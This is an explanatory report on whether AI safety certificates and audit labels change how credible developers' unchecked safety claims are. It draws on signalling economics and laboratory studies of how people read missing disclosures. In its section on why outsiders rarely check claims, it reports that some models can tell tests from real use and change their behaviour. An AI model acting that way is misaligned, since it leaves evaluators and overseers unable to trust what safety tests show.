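# Whether safety certification and audit labels change the credibility of AI developers' unverified safety claims

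## What is an unverified safety claim, and what could a label change?

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish many statements about safety, such as that they tested a model for dangerous abilities, that it stayed below some threshold of risk, or that its safeguards work. An unverified safety claim is a statement like these that no independent party has checked. When an outside party does check a claim, a certificate or audit report can make that check visible to the public. Once some claims carry such a label, people may trust the claims without one more or less than they did before, and it is not obvious which.

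By June 2026 two developers stood roughly on either side of this line. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reported testing GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1 respectively for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI let outside groups test GPT-5.5 before release. SecureBio looked at biology, Irregular at cybersecurity and Apollo Research at deceptive behaviour, and government institutes in the United States and Britain also took part. For Grok 4.1, the public has xAI's description of its own pre-deployment testing in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The institute found no outside tester named there.

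This contrast is not clear-cut. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers an earlier model, cites third-party testing of that model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's outside testers examined the model, which is different from reviewing OpenAI's own tests. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of developers' internal evaluations and found no mention of one at any of the nine companies. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5 falls below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the tests it listed in support are its own. A company can therefore make both checked and unchecked claims about the same model.

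### Claims, audits, certificates and labels

A safety claim is a developer's statement about the safety of its system or practices. An unverified claim is one that nobody has checked, which does not make it false or even doubtful. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. Many claims are verifiable in this sense but remain unverified because nobody with the necessary access has checked them.

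Publishing results does not verify them either. In July 2025, after the release of Grok 4, an adviser to xAI answered critics by saying that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no details of the results (Fortune, 2025). The Grok 4 model card, published in August, included results. This was useful because readers could see what xAI had measured and argue about it, but for most of it they still had only the company's word.

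An audit is an examination of a developer's systems, practices or statements by an independent party. This covers both a short test of an unreleased model and a long inspection of a whole company, so a reader can't tell from the word "audited" alone how thorough the examination was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define their term more narrowly, as rigorous verification that draws on deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, which they consider infeasible for now, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

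Certification is an independent body's statement that a system or organisation meets a set standard. It is closer to a yes or no than an audit, which can end in a list of criticisms. A label is the visible sign that a certificate or audit exists, such as a seal on a product page or a line in a model's documentation. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (*Bridging the Communication Gap*, 2025) showed 16 practitioners prototype AI labels that resembled the European Union's energy labels for appliances. One of them thought of shopping for a washing machine and called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves or leave it to a third party, but a mark that a company awards itself is another unverified claim.

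### Why outsiders can rarely check a claim themselves

Economists sort goods by how easily a buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge a shirt before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it. Buyers cannot judge some goods even after using them, and economists call these credence goods, an idea that goes back to Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Car repair is a standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a customer whose car runs again may still worry that the mechanic charged for work that was unnecessary or never done.

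Many safety claims about AI are of this type. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year learns whether it writes decent emails, but almost nothing about whether it could guide a trained biologist through making a pathogen. Asking it directly does not help much, because if it refuses, the user learns something about its refusals but nothing about its underlying ability. To measure that ability, OpenAI and Meta gave outside testers versions that ordinary customers cannot get, without the usual safety training or without filters.

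Confidentiality is another obstacle, and some of it is legitimate. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers withhold details of how someone might misuse a model for biological or chemical weapons because those details could help an attacker. Other facts are commercial secrets or need an expert to interpret them. Some systems are never released, so outsiders cannot try them. The International AI Safety Report (2026) found that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it once was.

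Specialists who follow the companies closely face the same problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Outside testing does not always solve this. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly tied to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, but outsiders cannot tell.

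Some safety claims are easier to check. Anyone can test whether a chatbot declines a particular request, and researchers can rerun a public benchmark. Claims about rare harms, hidden abilities and internal practices are harder to check, and they also have the most at stake.

A careless company can write much the same sentences as a careful one, at lower cost. A label could help readers tell the two apart. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with aviation in 2020, noting that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, norms, technologies and institutions around it, rather than its publicity about safety. An audit could supply part of that for AI. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a 2021 paper, says that for this to work, people must trust the auditor and failing an audit must have consequences.

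### Three beliefs that a label could change

Credibility here means how likely a listener thinks a claim is to be true. The listener might be a user, regulator, investor or insurer. A certificate may change three of the listener's beliefs.

A label could change how much people believe the certified claim itself. If an independent body confirms that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, people will presumably believe that claim more. Most discussion of labels is about this effect, which is the least puzzling one.

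One developer's certificate could also change how much listeners believe a rival's uncertified claim. Even if the rival's claim and model stay the same, a listener may wonder why the rival has no certificate. The resulting fall in credibility is the discount on uncertified claims. This discount could be zero, or even negative if a listener takes the certificate as a sign that the whole industry has become more careful.

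A label could also change how much people believe the certified developer's unchecked claims. This change is the carry-over. For example, people who hear that auditors confirmed a company's cybersecurity results may give more credit to its claims about AI self-improvement. The carry-over can also be negative, if the narrowness of the check draws attention to what it left out.

The discount and the carry-over are where the uncertainty lies, and both concern claims that remain exactly as unverified as they were.

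### The right comparison

To measure the discount, one has to take a single uncertified claim and ask how credible it is in two worlds, one where some other developers carry labels and one where nobody does. The developer, the wording and the published evidence must stay the same. In symbols, for a rival's claim r:

discount = (credibility of r without labels) − (credibility of r with labels)

It is tempting to do something easier, which is to show people a labelled and an unlabelled product side by side and see which they trust more. That gap mixes together several things:

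gap = (gain of the certified claim) + (difference that existed before labels) + (discount on the rival's claim)

The invented numbers below illustrate how little we can learn from the gap. In each row, people in the world with labels believe the certified claim 30 percentage points more than the rival's.

| What the label did | Certified claim, without → with labels | Rival's claim, without → with labels | Gap with labels | Discount |
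|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised only the certified claim | 50% → 80% | 50% → 50% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Raised one claim and lowered the other | 50% → 65% | 50% → 35% | 30 points | 15 points |
| Raised both claims | 50% → 90% | 50% → 60% | 30 points | −10 points |
| Changed nothing | 70% → 70% | 40% → 40% | 30 points | 0 points |

The last row is the main concern with real companies. Suppose a survey found that people believe OpenAI's statements about cyber risk more than xAI's. The difference might reflect the outside testing, but it might equally reflect the companies' reputations or how much each has published. Developers also choose whether to invite auditors, and those that do may already have been more trusted.

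The carry-over is likewise the difference between how credible a certified developer's unchecked claim is and how credible the same claim would be if the developer had no certificate. Comparing it with a rival's unchecked claim doesn't work, because a drop in the rival's credibility would also widen the gap and look like a carry-over.

An experiment can approximate the right comparison by randomly assigning people to see a market with or without labels, then asking everyone about an identical claim. Outside the laboratory, a researcher can follow uncertified firms before and after a label is introduced, ideally alongside similar firms in a market that never got one. The two methods measure slightly different things because real developers may react to labels by testing more thoroughly or toning down their claims. Belief in those claims could then rise because they have become truer, an effect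 that an experiment with fixed wording excludes by design.

"Without labels" can mean that no certificate exists, or that one exists but the listener has never heard of it. A missing label can lower someone's belief in a safety claim only if they know there could have been one.

### Belief and justified belief

Actual credibility is how likely listeners think a claim is to be true, and warranted credibility is how likely they should think it is, given the evidence available to them. A large change in listeners' belief can still be mistaken. Brundage and colleagues describe the aim of auditing as "well-calibrated trust", and Fischer and colleagues likewise want users' trust to match how trustworthy a system actually is, which is different from wanting more trust.

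Suppose ten developers all say that their model cannot help a novice build a weapon, and six of them are right. A listener who knows this but cannot tell the ten apart should give each claim a 60% chance of being true. If an auditor then certifies one of the six truthful developers, five of the nine remaining claims are true, so the listener should give each about a 56% chance. If the auditor instead certifies five of the six, only one of the five remaining claims is true, and the chance falls to 20%. A listener who dropped to 20% in the first case would be badly unfair to the uncertified developers. How far the listener should lower the estimate depends on how many truthful developers would have obtained a certificate, which economists' signalling models try to work out.

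Carry-over can also be unjustified. Checking one claim is evidence about another only to the extent that the two share something, such as the same staff or the same habits of honest reporting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company gave third-party evaluators an early snapshot of the model to test its refusal policy, meaning the rules about which requests it declines. A reader who remembers only that outsiders tested Grok 4.20 may give credit to statements about biology or deception that those testers had no part in. Auditors in other fields call this the expectations gap, where the public believes an audit guarantees more than the auditor agreed to examine.

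Researchers can fairly easily find out what people believe by asking them. But they need some knowledge of how often such claims are true to judge whether the belief is warranted, and outsiders usually cannot check this for AI developers' claims.

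## When should a missing certificate lower belief in a claim?

A missing certificate is evidence against a safety claim only if developers whose claims are true are more likely to have certificates than developers whose claims are false. The larger that difference, the more a missing certificate should lower belief in the claim. Since 1970, economists have studied when such a difference arises, mostly in markets for used cars, labor and consumer goods. Sellers in these markets know more than buyers, much as a developer knows more than its readers about how it tested a model.

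### What a claim is worth by itself

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when owners of used cars know which ones are bad and buyers do not. In one example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every sale would leave both sides better off. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars they value at less than p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at 3p/4. That is less than p, so nobody buys, whatever the price.

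AI developers do not leave the market when readers distrust them, so the market collapse Akerlof describes does not apply to them, but they still have the same weak incentive to supply quality. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by the group's average, most of the benefit of good quality goes to the group. A developer that spends an extra year on safety testing makes all developers' safety claims slightly more credible, including those of its careless rivals.

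Telling people about the extra year helps little if a careless rival can say the same. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and carries no penalty if false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages are more informative when the two want similar things.

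In a standard version of their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver tries to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be too high by an amount b. If b is 0.1, the sender can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then guesses 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of the range. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so they don't prefer either message. If b is 0.25 or more, the sender can't credibly convey anything about the number.

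A company selling a model usually wants customers and regulators to believe the model is safe whether or not it is, which corresponds to a large b. If the company's safety claims were cheap talk, a listener should ignore them and rely on what is known about developers in general. Most real claims are not pure cheap talk, because a false one can lead to a lawsuit or a scandal.

### How a certificate separates developers

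A certificate can help distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which a bare claim cannot do, if careless developers find it harder to get. Spence (1973) worked this out for education in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Suppose that 40% of applicants produce 1 unit of value and 60% produce 2. Getting education y requires y in money and effort from the less productive applicants and only y/2 from the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

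If y\* is above 1, education costs less productive applicants more than the one unit of pay they would gain, so they skip it. If y\* is below 2, education costs more productive applicants less than that gain, so they get it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts applicants perfectly, and the employer's rule is correct.

Without education as a signal, the employer would have paid everyone the average, 1.6. With it, applicants without a degree get 1, although their work hasn't changed. This is the original model of the discount on uncertified claims. The educated may lose as well. Their pay minus the cost of their education is less than 1.5, down from 1.6, but any of them who gave up the degree would be paid only 1. In this example, signalling can benefit the educated only if they are a minority. Education doesn't improve anyone's work in Spence's example, but an audit may find a flaw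 that the developer then fixes, which is valuable in itself.

Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal is easier to acquire for the more able. For AI, this means a careful developer must find an audit easier to pass than a careless one does. Listeners learn nothing from an audit that every developer passes with equal ease. The section "What if the certifier is lax or little known?" discusses this problem.

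The same applicants can also end up in different situations, depending on what employers expect. If the required level of education is too high to be worth it for anyone, nobody gets the degree, employers go on paying 1.6, and lacking a degree means nothing. If the required level is low and employers assume the worst of anyone below it, everybody gets the degree. Employers then learn nothing about an applicant from a degree, but lacking one would be disastrous for the applicant. Since nobody goes without, employers never see evidence that might correct their assumption. A listener therefore needs some idea of which situation an industry is in before drawing conclusions from a missing certificate.

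### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a stronger conclusion about sellers who can prove what they say. These sellers can be silent or vague but cannot lie, because buyers can check any statement at no cost. Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, buyers can infer that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty.

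The process that leads there is called unraveling. Suppose five developers have safety practices that rank from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each knows its own level and wants listeners to rate it as highly as possible. A free and accurate certificate would show a developer's exact level. Listeners rate each uncertified developer at the average level of all those still uncertified.

| Round | Levels without a certificate | Rating of a developer without one | Who gains by getting one |
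|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | nobody |

Each time the better developers get certified, the average level of those without a certificate falls, which gives the next best a reason to get certified too. In the end, only the worst developer has no certificate, and listeners rate it correctly. The developer at level 3 was content with a rating of 3 in the first round and got certified only because its rating was about to fall to 2.

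A listener who understands the incentives can go straight to the last line of the table without waiting for the rounds to play out. Grossman stresses that buyers need no experience with the seller to do this, whereas Spence's employers learn over time how education and productivity go together. This difference matters for a young industry such as AI, where nobody has a long record of certificates to learn from. The section "Do people notice when a label is missing?" covers laboratory tests of whether real people reason this way.

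Grossman also argues that if sellers can back up a statement for free, buyers will assume that any seller who doesn't is lying, and will treat the statement as silence. Applied to AI, this is the harshest possible reading of an uncertified safety claim, because it means readers should give the claim no weight and assume that the developer is the worst of its kind.

Milgrom says the result requires communication to be free and the buyer to be able to detect when the seller is withholding information. He adds that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a safety report can seldom verify that.

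### How far belief should fall

Most cases lie between full unraveling and no effect, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the discount. Suppose that 60% of developers are careful, so that their safety claims are true, and that 40% are careless and their claims false. All of them claim to be safe. The claim alone tells a listener nothing, so before any certificates exist its credibility is 60%. If a is the share of careful developers that get a certificate and b the share of careless ones, then

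credibility of an uncertified claim = 0.6(1 − a) / [0.6(1 − a) + 0.4(1 − b)]

The table below starts with 100 developers, 60 careful and 40 careless, and counts those with no public certificate or test result. In the last two cases, the auditors make no mistakes.

| What happens | Careful, no result shown | Careless, no result shown | Credibility of their claims | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
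| 80% of careful and 10% of careless developers get certificates | 12 | 36 | 25% | 35 points |
| 5% of careful and no careless developers get certificates | 57 | 40 | 59% | 1 point |
| Auditors check a random half and publish passes and failures | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0 points |
| Auditors check a random half and publish only failures | 60 | 20 | 75% | −15 points |

How much a missing certificate should lower belief in a developer's safety claim depends on how many careful developers get certificates. If hardly any do, and only three of 100 developers are certified, the certificate is flawless evidence about those three but almost no evidence about the other 97. The certificate's rigour has little to do with how much people should distrust developers without it, though hearing about a rigorous new certificate may tempt them to distrust all of those developers.

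When auditors check developers at random, the credibility of an unlabelled claim depends on which results they publish. If they publish every result, a developer has no published result only because it wasn't selected, which is unrelated to how careful it is, so credibility stays at 60%. If they publish only failures, credibility rises to 75%, because some of the careless developers are no longer in the group without a published result. If they publish only passes, that group has 30 careful and 40 careless developers, and credibility drops to 43%.

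Whether a missing certificate should lower belief in a developer's claim depends on who decides which developers are checked and which results become public. It should if developers volunteer and can keep failures private, but not if a regulator picks whom to check and publishes every result. The publication rules for AI are still unsettled. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside assessors could work within AI companies, describes options ranging from publishing nothing about a review to detailed or continuing public reports. Keeping more of a review private may make companies more willing to let assessors in, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell what a lack of published results means.

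Listeners rarely know what share of careful developers has a certificate, but they may know what share of all developers has one, which limits how much they should discount an uncertified developer's claim. The discount is largest if every certificate went to a careful developer. In that case, credibility that starts at 60% falls to about 59% if 3% of all developers are certified, and to 50% if 20% are. A large discount is therefore a mistake while certificates are rare, regardless of why the holders got them.

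In the first case in the table, 52 developers have certificates, and 48 of those are careful, so their claims deserve about 92% credibility. The claims of the other 48 developers deserve 25%. The average over all 100 is still 60%, because certificates by themselves don't make anyone more careful. Any increase in belief that certified developers deserve therefore requires a decrease for the others. Milgrom's proof of unraveling also relies on the fact that the average of correctly revised beliefs equals the original belief. The average can rise only if developers respond to certification by becoming more careful, and then even uncertified claims might gain credibility.

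### What stops unraveling

Unraveling is often incomplete in practice, according to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden differences between AI systems affect markets for them. This happens for several reasons, which affect a listener's reading of a missing certificate in different ways.

Suppose that in the example with five developers, a certificate costs as much as a developer would gain from a rating 1.2 levels higher. The level 5 developer still gains from certification, ending up with 3.8 instead of 3. Once level 5 is certified, level 4 gains too, with 2.8 instead of 2.5. Level 3 would end up with 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gets by staying uncertified with levels 1 and 2, so unraveling stops there. Listeners should therefore rate a developer without a certificate at 2, even though this underrates the one at level 3.

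The same developers and fee can also support a different outcome if listeners start with different expectations. If listeners had initially rated uncertified developers at 1.5, level 3 would have paid for a certificate, since the 1.8 it kept after the fee would be more than 1.5. That would have left only levels 1 and 2 uncertified, making the rating of 1.5 correct. At a fee of 2.5, not even the best developer would seek a certificate. Grossman considers the extreme case where proving quality costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products. No seller then proves quality, and Akerlof's problem returns unless sellers find another way to show it.

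In these examples everyone pays the same fee and gains the same from a higher rating. But a small company may gain much less from a certificate than a large one with many corporate customers. If small companies don't get certified for that reason, a missing certificate is evidence about a developer's size and only weak evidence about how careful it is.

**Unavailable or unsuitable certifiers.** If nobody offers a certificate, or the few qualified auditors have no time, few careful developers will have one, so its absence should lower belief only slightly. Spence describes a less obvious case, in which education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to stop less productive applicants from imitating the more productive ones, and three units are not worth it for the more productive. Education then cannot sort the applicants, even though it is less burdensome for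 the more productive ones. Similarly, if the only AI audits on offer were a short questionnaire and a two-year inspection, careful developers might have no useful way to stand out.

A pass-or-fail certificate also stops the process early. If the standard is set at level 4, developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 all fail, and listeners rate them all at 2, the average. The developer at level 3 cannot show that it is better than a 2.

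Some developers have no certificate because their model is unfinished or their audit is still under way. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five levels, and only one of each pair has completed an audit. The audited developers at levels 3 to 5 show their results, while those at levels 1 and 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that are still waiting. The silent group then has seven members, five without a result and two with bad ones. Their average level is 18/7, or about 2.6, compared with 1 under full unraveling, so showing a result helps a developer at level 3 but not one at level 2.

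If listeners knew which developers had completed an audit, they could distinguish those withholding results from those with none to report. A public register of which audits have started and finished would make silence much more informative, even if the register contained no results. Milgrom mentions uncertainty about how much data a seller has as a promising extension of his model but leaves it for others.

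Milgrom solves a case in which the seller has many pieces of data and the buyer can take in only a few. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those reported. Similarly, if readers know that a developer ran 20 comparable safety tests and published five, they should expect the other 15 to have gone no better than the weakest of the five. *When Life Gives You AI* describes AI suppliers as free to highlight favourable benchmarks while playing down limitations and safety risks. If a company reports selectively and doesn't disclose how many tests it ran, even a sceptical reader won't know how much to discount its report.

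The best developers may skip the certificate because people already think well of them. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this countersignalling in *Too cool for school?* Their model has low, medium and high types, and listeners have some other, imperfect information about each. Medium types signal so that nobody mistakes them for low types. High types can rely on the other information to distinguish them from low types, so they save the cost of signalling. Not signalling then shows confidence and sets them apart from medium types, who could not risk it. In experiments, Feltovich and colleagues found that people can learn to behave this way.

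Suppose the 60 careful developers consist of 20 outstanding and 40 merely competent ones, and only the competent get certificates. The uncertified developers are then the 20 outstanding and the 40 careless, so a listener who knows nothing else should give an uncertified claim a 33% chance of being true. Now suppose specialists speak well of 90% of the outstanding developers and 10% of the careless ones. The uncertified developers they speak well of are then 18 outstanding and 4 careless, so the listener should give these developers' claims an 82% chance of being true. A listener who follows what specialists say should therefore hardly lower their belief in a well-regarded developer's claim because a certificate is missing.

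Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, study employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. Some able workers forgo education, and the better-informed firms recognise and hire them. In AI, an expert at a government institute and an ordinary customer could likewise draw different conclusions from the same missing certificate, and both could be right given what they know. But careless developers can also say they need no certificate, so a listener should accept this only when there is good evidence about the developer from other sources.

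### Penalties in place of a certificate

So far an uncertified claim has been free to make. If lying is expensive enough, a listener can believe a claim that nobody has checked. Take a firm that can make a certified claim, make an uncertified claim or make no claim at all. Buyers have good reason to believe its uncertified claim if

price ≤ cost of making the claim + expected penalty for lying

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The price on the left is what a firm can earn if buyers believe its claim. When the condition holds, a firm with a bad product cannot profit by lying, so only firms with good products make the claim, and buyers are right to believe it.

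Suppose a developer gains 10 from being believed, and making the claim costs 1. If the fine for lying is 50 and a lie has a 10% chance of being exposed, lying costs 1 + 5 = 6 on average, so careless developers will lie. If the chance of exposure rises to 20%, lying costs 11 on average, which is more than they gain, so they stop. A missing certificate should then not lower belief in a claim, even if most rivals have certificates, because listeners learn nothing from a certificate that they can't already learn from the claim.

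Mandatory certification can leave listeners knowing less if penalties already keep claims honest. With the same numbers, careful developers can make an uncertified claim at a cost of 1, and listeners believe them. Suppose a law then bans safety claims without a certificate, which costs 12. A claim now costs more than it is worth, so careful developers say nothing, just like careless ones, and listeners can no longer tell them apart. If a certificate cost 4, careful developers would get certified, but they would pay four times as much to tell listeners the same thing. Where penalties are too weak to stop lying, an affordable mandatory certificate does add information.

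Real penalties are often large enough to discourage some lies but too small to stop all of them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this situation. A sender loses more the bigger the lie, and the loss may come from a chance of detection, the work of falsifying numbers or a dislike of lying. With no such loss, the model is one of cheap talk, and with a very large one, nearly everyone tells the truth. In between, almost every sender exaggerates, and receivers expect it and adjust. A sender who told the truth would be underrated, because the receiver would subtract for exaggeration that was not there.

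In Kartik's model, senders exaggerate, but low-quality senders still make distinct claims, from which a receiver can work out the truth. High-quality senders cluster at the strongest claims available, which makes them harder to tell apart. If AI developers behave similarly, readers will have the most trouble telling good developers from middling ones when both make claims such as "this model poses no significant risk." A certificate would add the most information to claims of that kind, and its absence could also matter most for them.

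Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, find that a fine for false claims is not always better than no fine. They model two competing firms, each with a product of high or low quality. Without a fine, buyers ignore claims of quality and judge quality by price. Price can signal quality only if a low-quality firm earns enough at its low price that it does not copy the high price. That firm must therefore sell to some buyers even when the better product is available and worth the extra money.

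A moderate fine makes claims more believable, so high-quality firms start paying to make them in order to compete. But low-quality firms still have a strong incentive to imitate them, and some buyers still get the worse product. The benefit to society is too small to justify the added expense of these claims, so Janssen and Roy conclude that low fines are always worse than no fines. High fines are better than no fines if making a truthful claim is fairly cheap, but worse if it is expensive.

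That conclusion depends on price being the alternative source of information. People rarely use the price of a chatbot subscription to judge whether the model could help someone build a weapon, so the case against low fines is weaker for AI. The part about cost is more relevant. If false safety claims carry a heavy penalty and establishing the truth requires expensive testing, careful developers may say less, and listeners would then have to interpret silence instead of a claim.

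### Reputation in place of a certificate

A company can also lose future business if people catch it in a lie. Akerlof lists brand names, along with guarantees and licensing, among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Brand names do this because a disappointed customer can retaliate by not coming back. The best-known model of this is in Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). According to Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers in this model expect to charge more than it costs to produce one more unit, and they keep quality high to avoid losing those future profits.

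A developer's reputation can make its uncertified claim believable in the same way as the threat of a fine. In the example above, a developer gains 9 from lying, after the cost of the claim. If the chance of exposure is 10%, an established developer that would lose 100 in future profits if exposed has an expected loss of 10, so it is better off telling the truth. A newcomer with only 20 at stake has an expected loss of 2, so it is better off lying. A listener should therefore discount the newcomer's uncertified claim but not the established developer's, even if the two claims are identical.

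*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) applies this idea to an online market. A seller can offer a third-party certificate, describe the item's quality without one, or make no claim. Buyers see that choice and the seller's reputation, and pay up to the item's expected value. If a good item is worth 100 and a bad one nothing, buyers who think a claim of good quality is 60% likely to be true will pay up to 60. Sellers with better reputations have more to lose by lying, so they need a certificate less, and not having one should lower their price less.

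Spence limited his model to people who signal too rarely to build a reputation, such as most job applicants. Their signals are credible because of what they cost, while reputation plays that role for more prominent participants in a market. The largest AI developers publish safety claims with every major model release, so their incentives are more like a well-known brand's than a job applicant's. Models like Spence's may therefore overstate how much a missing certificate should lower belief in these developers' claims, and understate how much it should lower belief in a little-known start-up's.

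Fines and reputation deter a lie only if someone might eventually discover it, which is unlikely for claims about a model's hidden abilities or a company's internal procedures. If the chance of exposure in the example were 1%, the fine or the lost profits would have to reach 900 to deter a lie worth 9. Even a famous company's word gives a listener little protection against false claims of this kind, and a missing certificate should lower belief in such a claim if most careful developers have one.

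## Do people notice when a label is missing?

The calculations in the previous section assume that a listener treats a missing certificate as evidence and works out what it implies. People do this only in part. In a laboratory game, players who saw that someone had withheld a result lowered their estimate, but usually by too little. When some news headlines carry warnings, some readers assume that the headlines without one have passed a check. The experiments below use secret numbers, headlines and virtual goods, and the section "Do labels on some AI systems reduce trust in the others?" covers AI.

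### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unraveling with a game. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to one player, the sender. The sender either reports the number to a second player, the receiver, or says nothing. Senders cannot lie, and receivers know this. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half.

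A receiver earns 110 points for a correct guess, 90 for a guess that is off by 1, and less for larger errors. Whatever the real number is, the sender earns 110 points if the receiver guesses 5, 90 for a guess of 4, and less for lower guesses. The sender is like a developer that has an accurate audit result and wants to look as safe as possible. Under full unraveling, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw no report.

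Jin and colleagues had 324 people play 45 rounds each, with partners drawn at random every round. Senders reported 93–97% of the 5s, 78–85% of the 3s, 42–50% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. An unreported number was therefore likely to be low, but it was not always a 1. The table shows how receivers interpreted silence. Only some groups learned the real number after each round, and only some players switched between sender and receiver.

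| Group | Average withheld number | Average guess | Error, all rounds | Error, first 15 rounds | Error, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A receiver who ignored a sender's silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Without feedback, receivers' guesses moved about 60% of the way from 3 to the true average of the withheld numbers. Always guessing 1, the worst case, would have been too low by 0.7 to 0.8, a larger error than the receivers made. Grossman's harsh reading of an unproven claim would have been unfair to the many silent senders who had a 2 or a 3.

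Individual people also differed widely from these averages. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most were close to one extreme or the other. Some largely inferred that a withheld number was unfavorable, while others treated it much like any other number.

Part of the error came from receivers misjudging what senders do. In the groups without feedback, receivers thought that senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, but the real figure was about 42%. Receivers therefore overestimated the share of silent senders who had middling numbers. Senders judged receivers much more accurately. Those in fixed roles expected an average guess of 2.27 after silence, and the real average was 2.24. A sender with a 2 was right to expect a slightly better result from staying silent than from reporting it. Even people who had played both roles tended to be too trusting as receivers,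 despite being shrewd as senders.

Jin and colleagues tried several ways of improving receivers' guesses. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not measurably change how much receivers lost through their errors. Showing players how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number did not lower guesses about withheld numbers in the next five rounds. Only feedback after every round clearly worked. By the last 15 rounds, it had almost removed the error, and senders had begun to report more of their 2s.

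Readers of AI safety claims rarely get feedback of this kind. Jin and colleagues expect buyers to learn about the crunchiness of cereal, which they discover at once, but not about the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen. A claim about a model's hidden abilities is more like the kitchen. The result about statistics is also discouraging, because it suggests that people might not learn what a missing certificate means just from published figures on the share of developers that have one. But five rounds is a short test, and a regulator or insurer would have more time and better reasons to study the figures than a student in a laboratory.

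Silence is also unusually easy to interpret in the game, because receivers were told that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report. A customer reading about a new model is told nothing similar and may not know that a certificate exists, so the customer may well be less suspicious than the receivers were. Less suspicion is warranted outside the game, however. Every sender in the game had a result and could show it for free, whereas some careful developers have no certificate because of its cost or because nobody offers a suitable one.

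Senders in the game also could not stay silent out of confidence, as some senders do outside the laboratory. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research by Luca and Smith, which found that top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

Another difference is that the silent sender says nothing, whereas an uncertified developer usually tells people that its model is safe. People may give that statement some weight even if they would have been suspicious of silence, and the game cannot measure how much.

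### When a missing label means a missing warning

In December 2016 Facebook began putting a "Disputed" tag on news stories that outside fact-checkers had found false. Readers could take a missing tag to mean that nobody had checked the story, or that someone had checked it and found nothing wrong. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) predicted that some people would assume the latter, so that tagging some false stories would make untagged stories more believable, which is the effect the title refers to.

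Their model shows that the inference can be reasonable. A reader starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how often fact-checkers examine headlines, and how often they make mistakes. When the checkers tag some of the false headlines, a larger share of the untagged ones is true. The same reasoning applies to the previous section's example, in which auditors check developers at random and publish only failures, which raised the credibility of the other developers from 60% to 75%.

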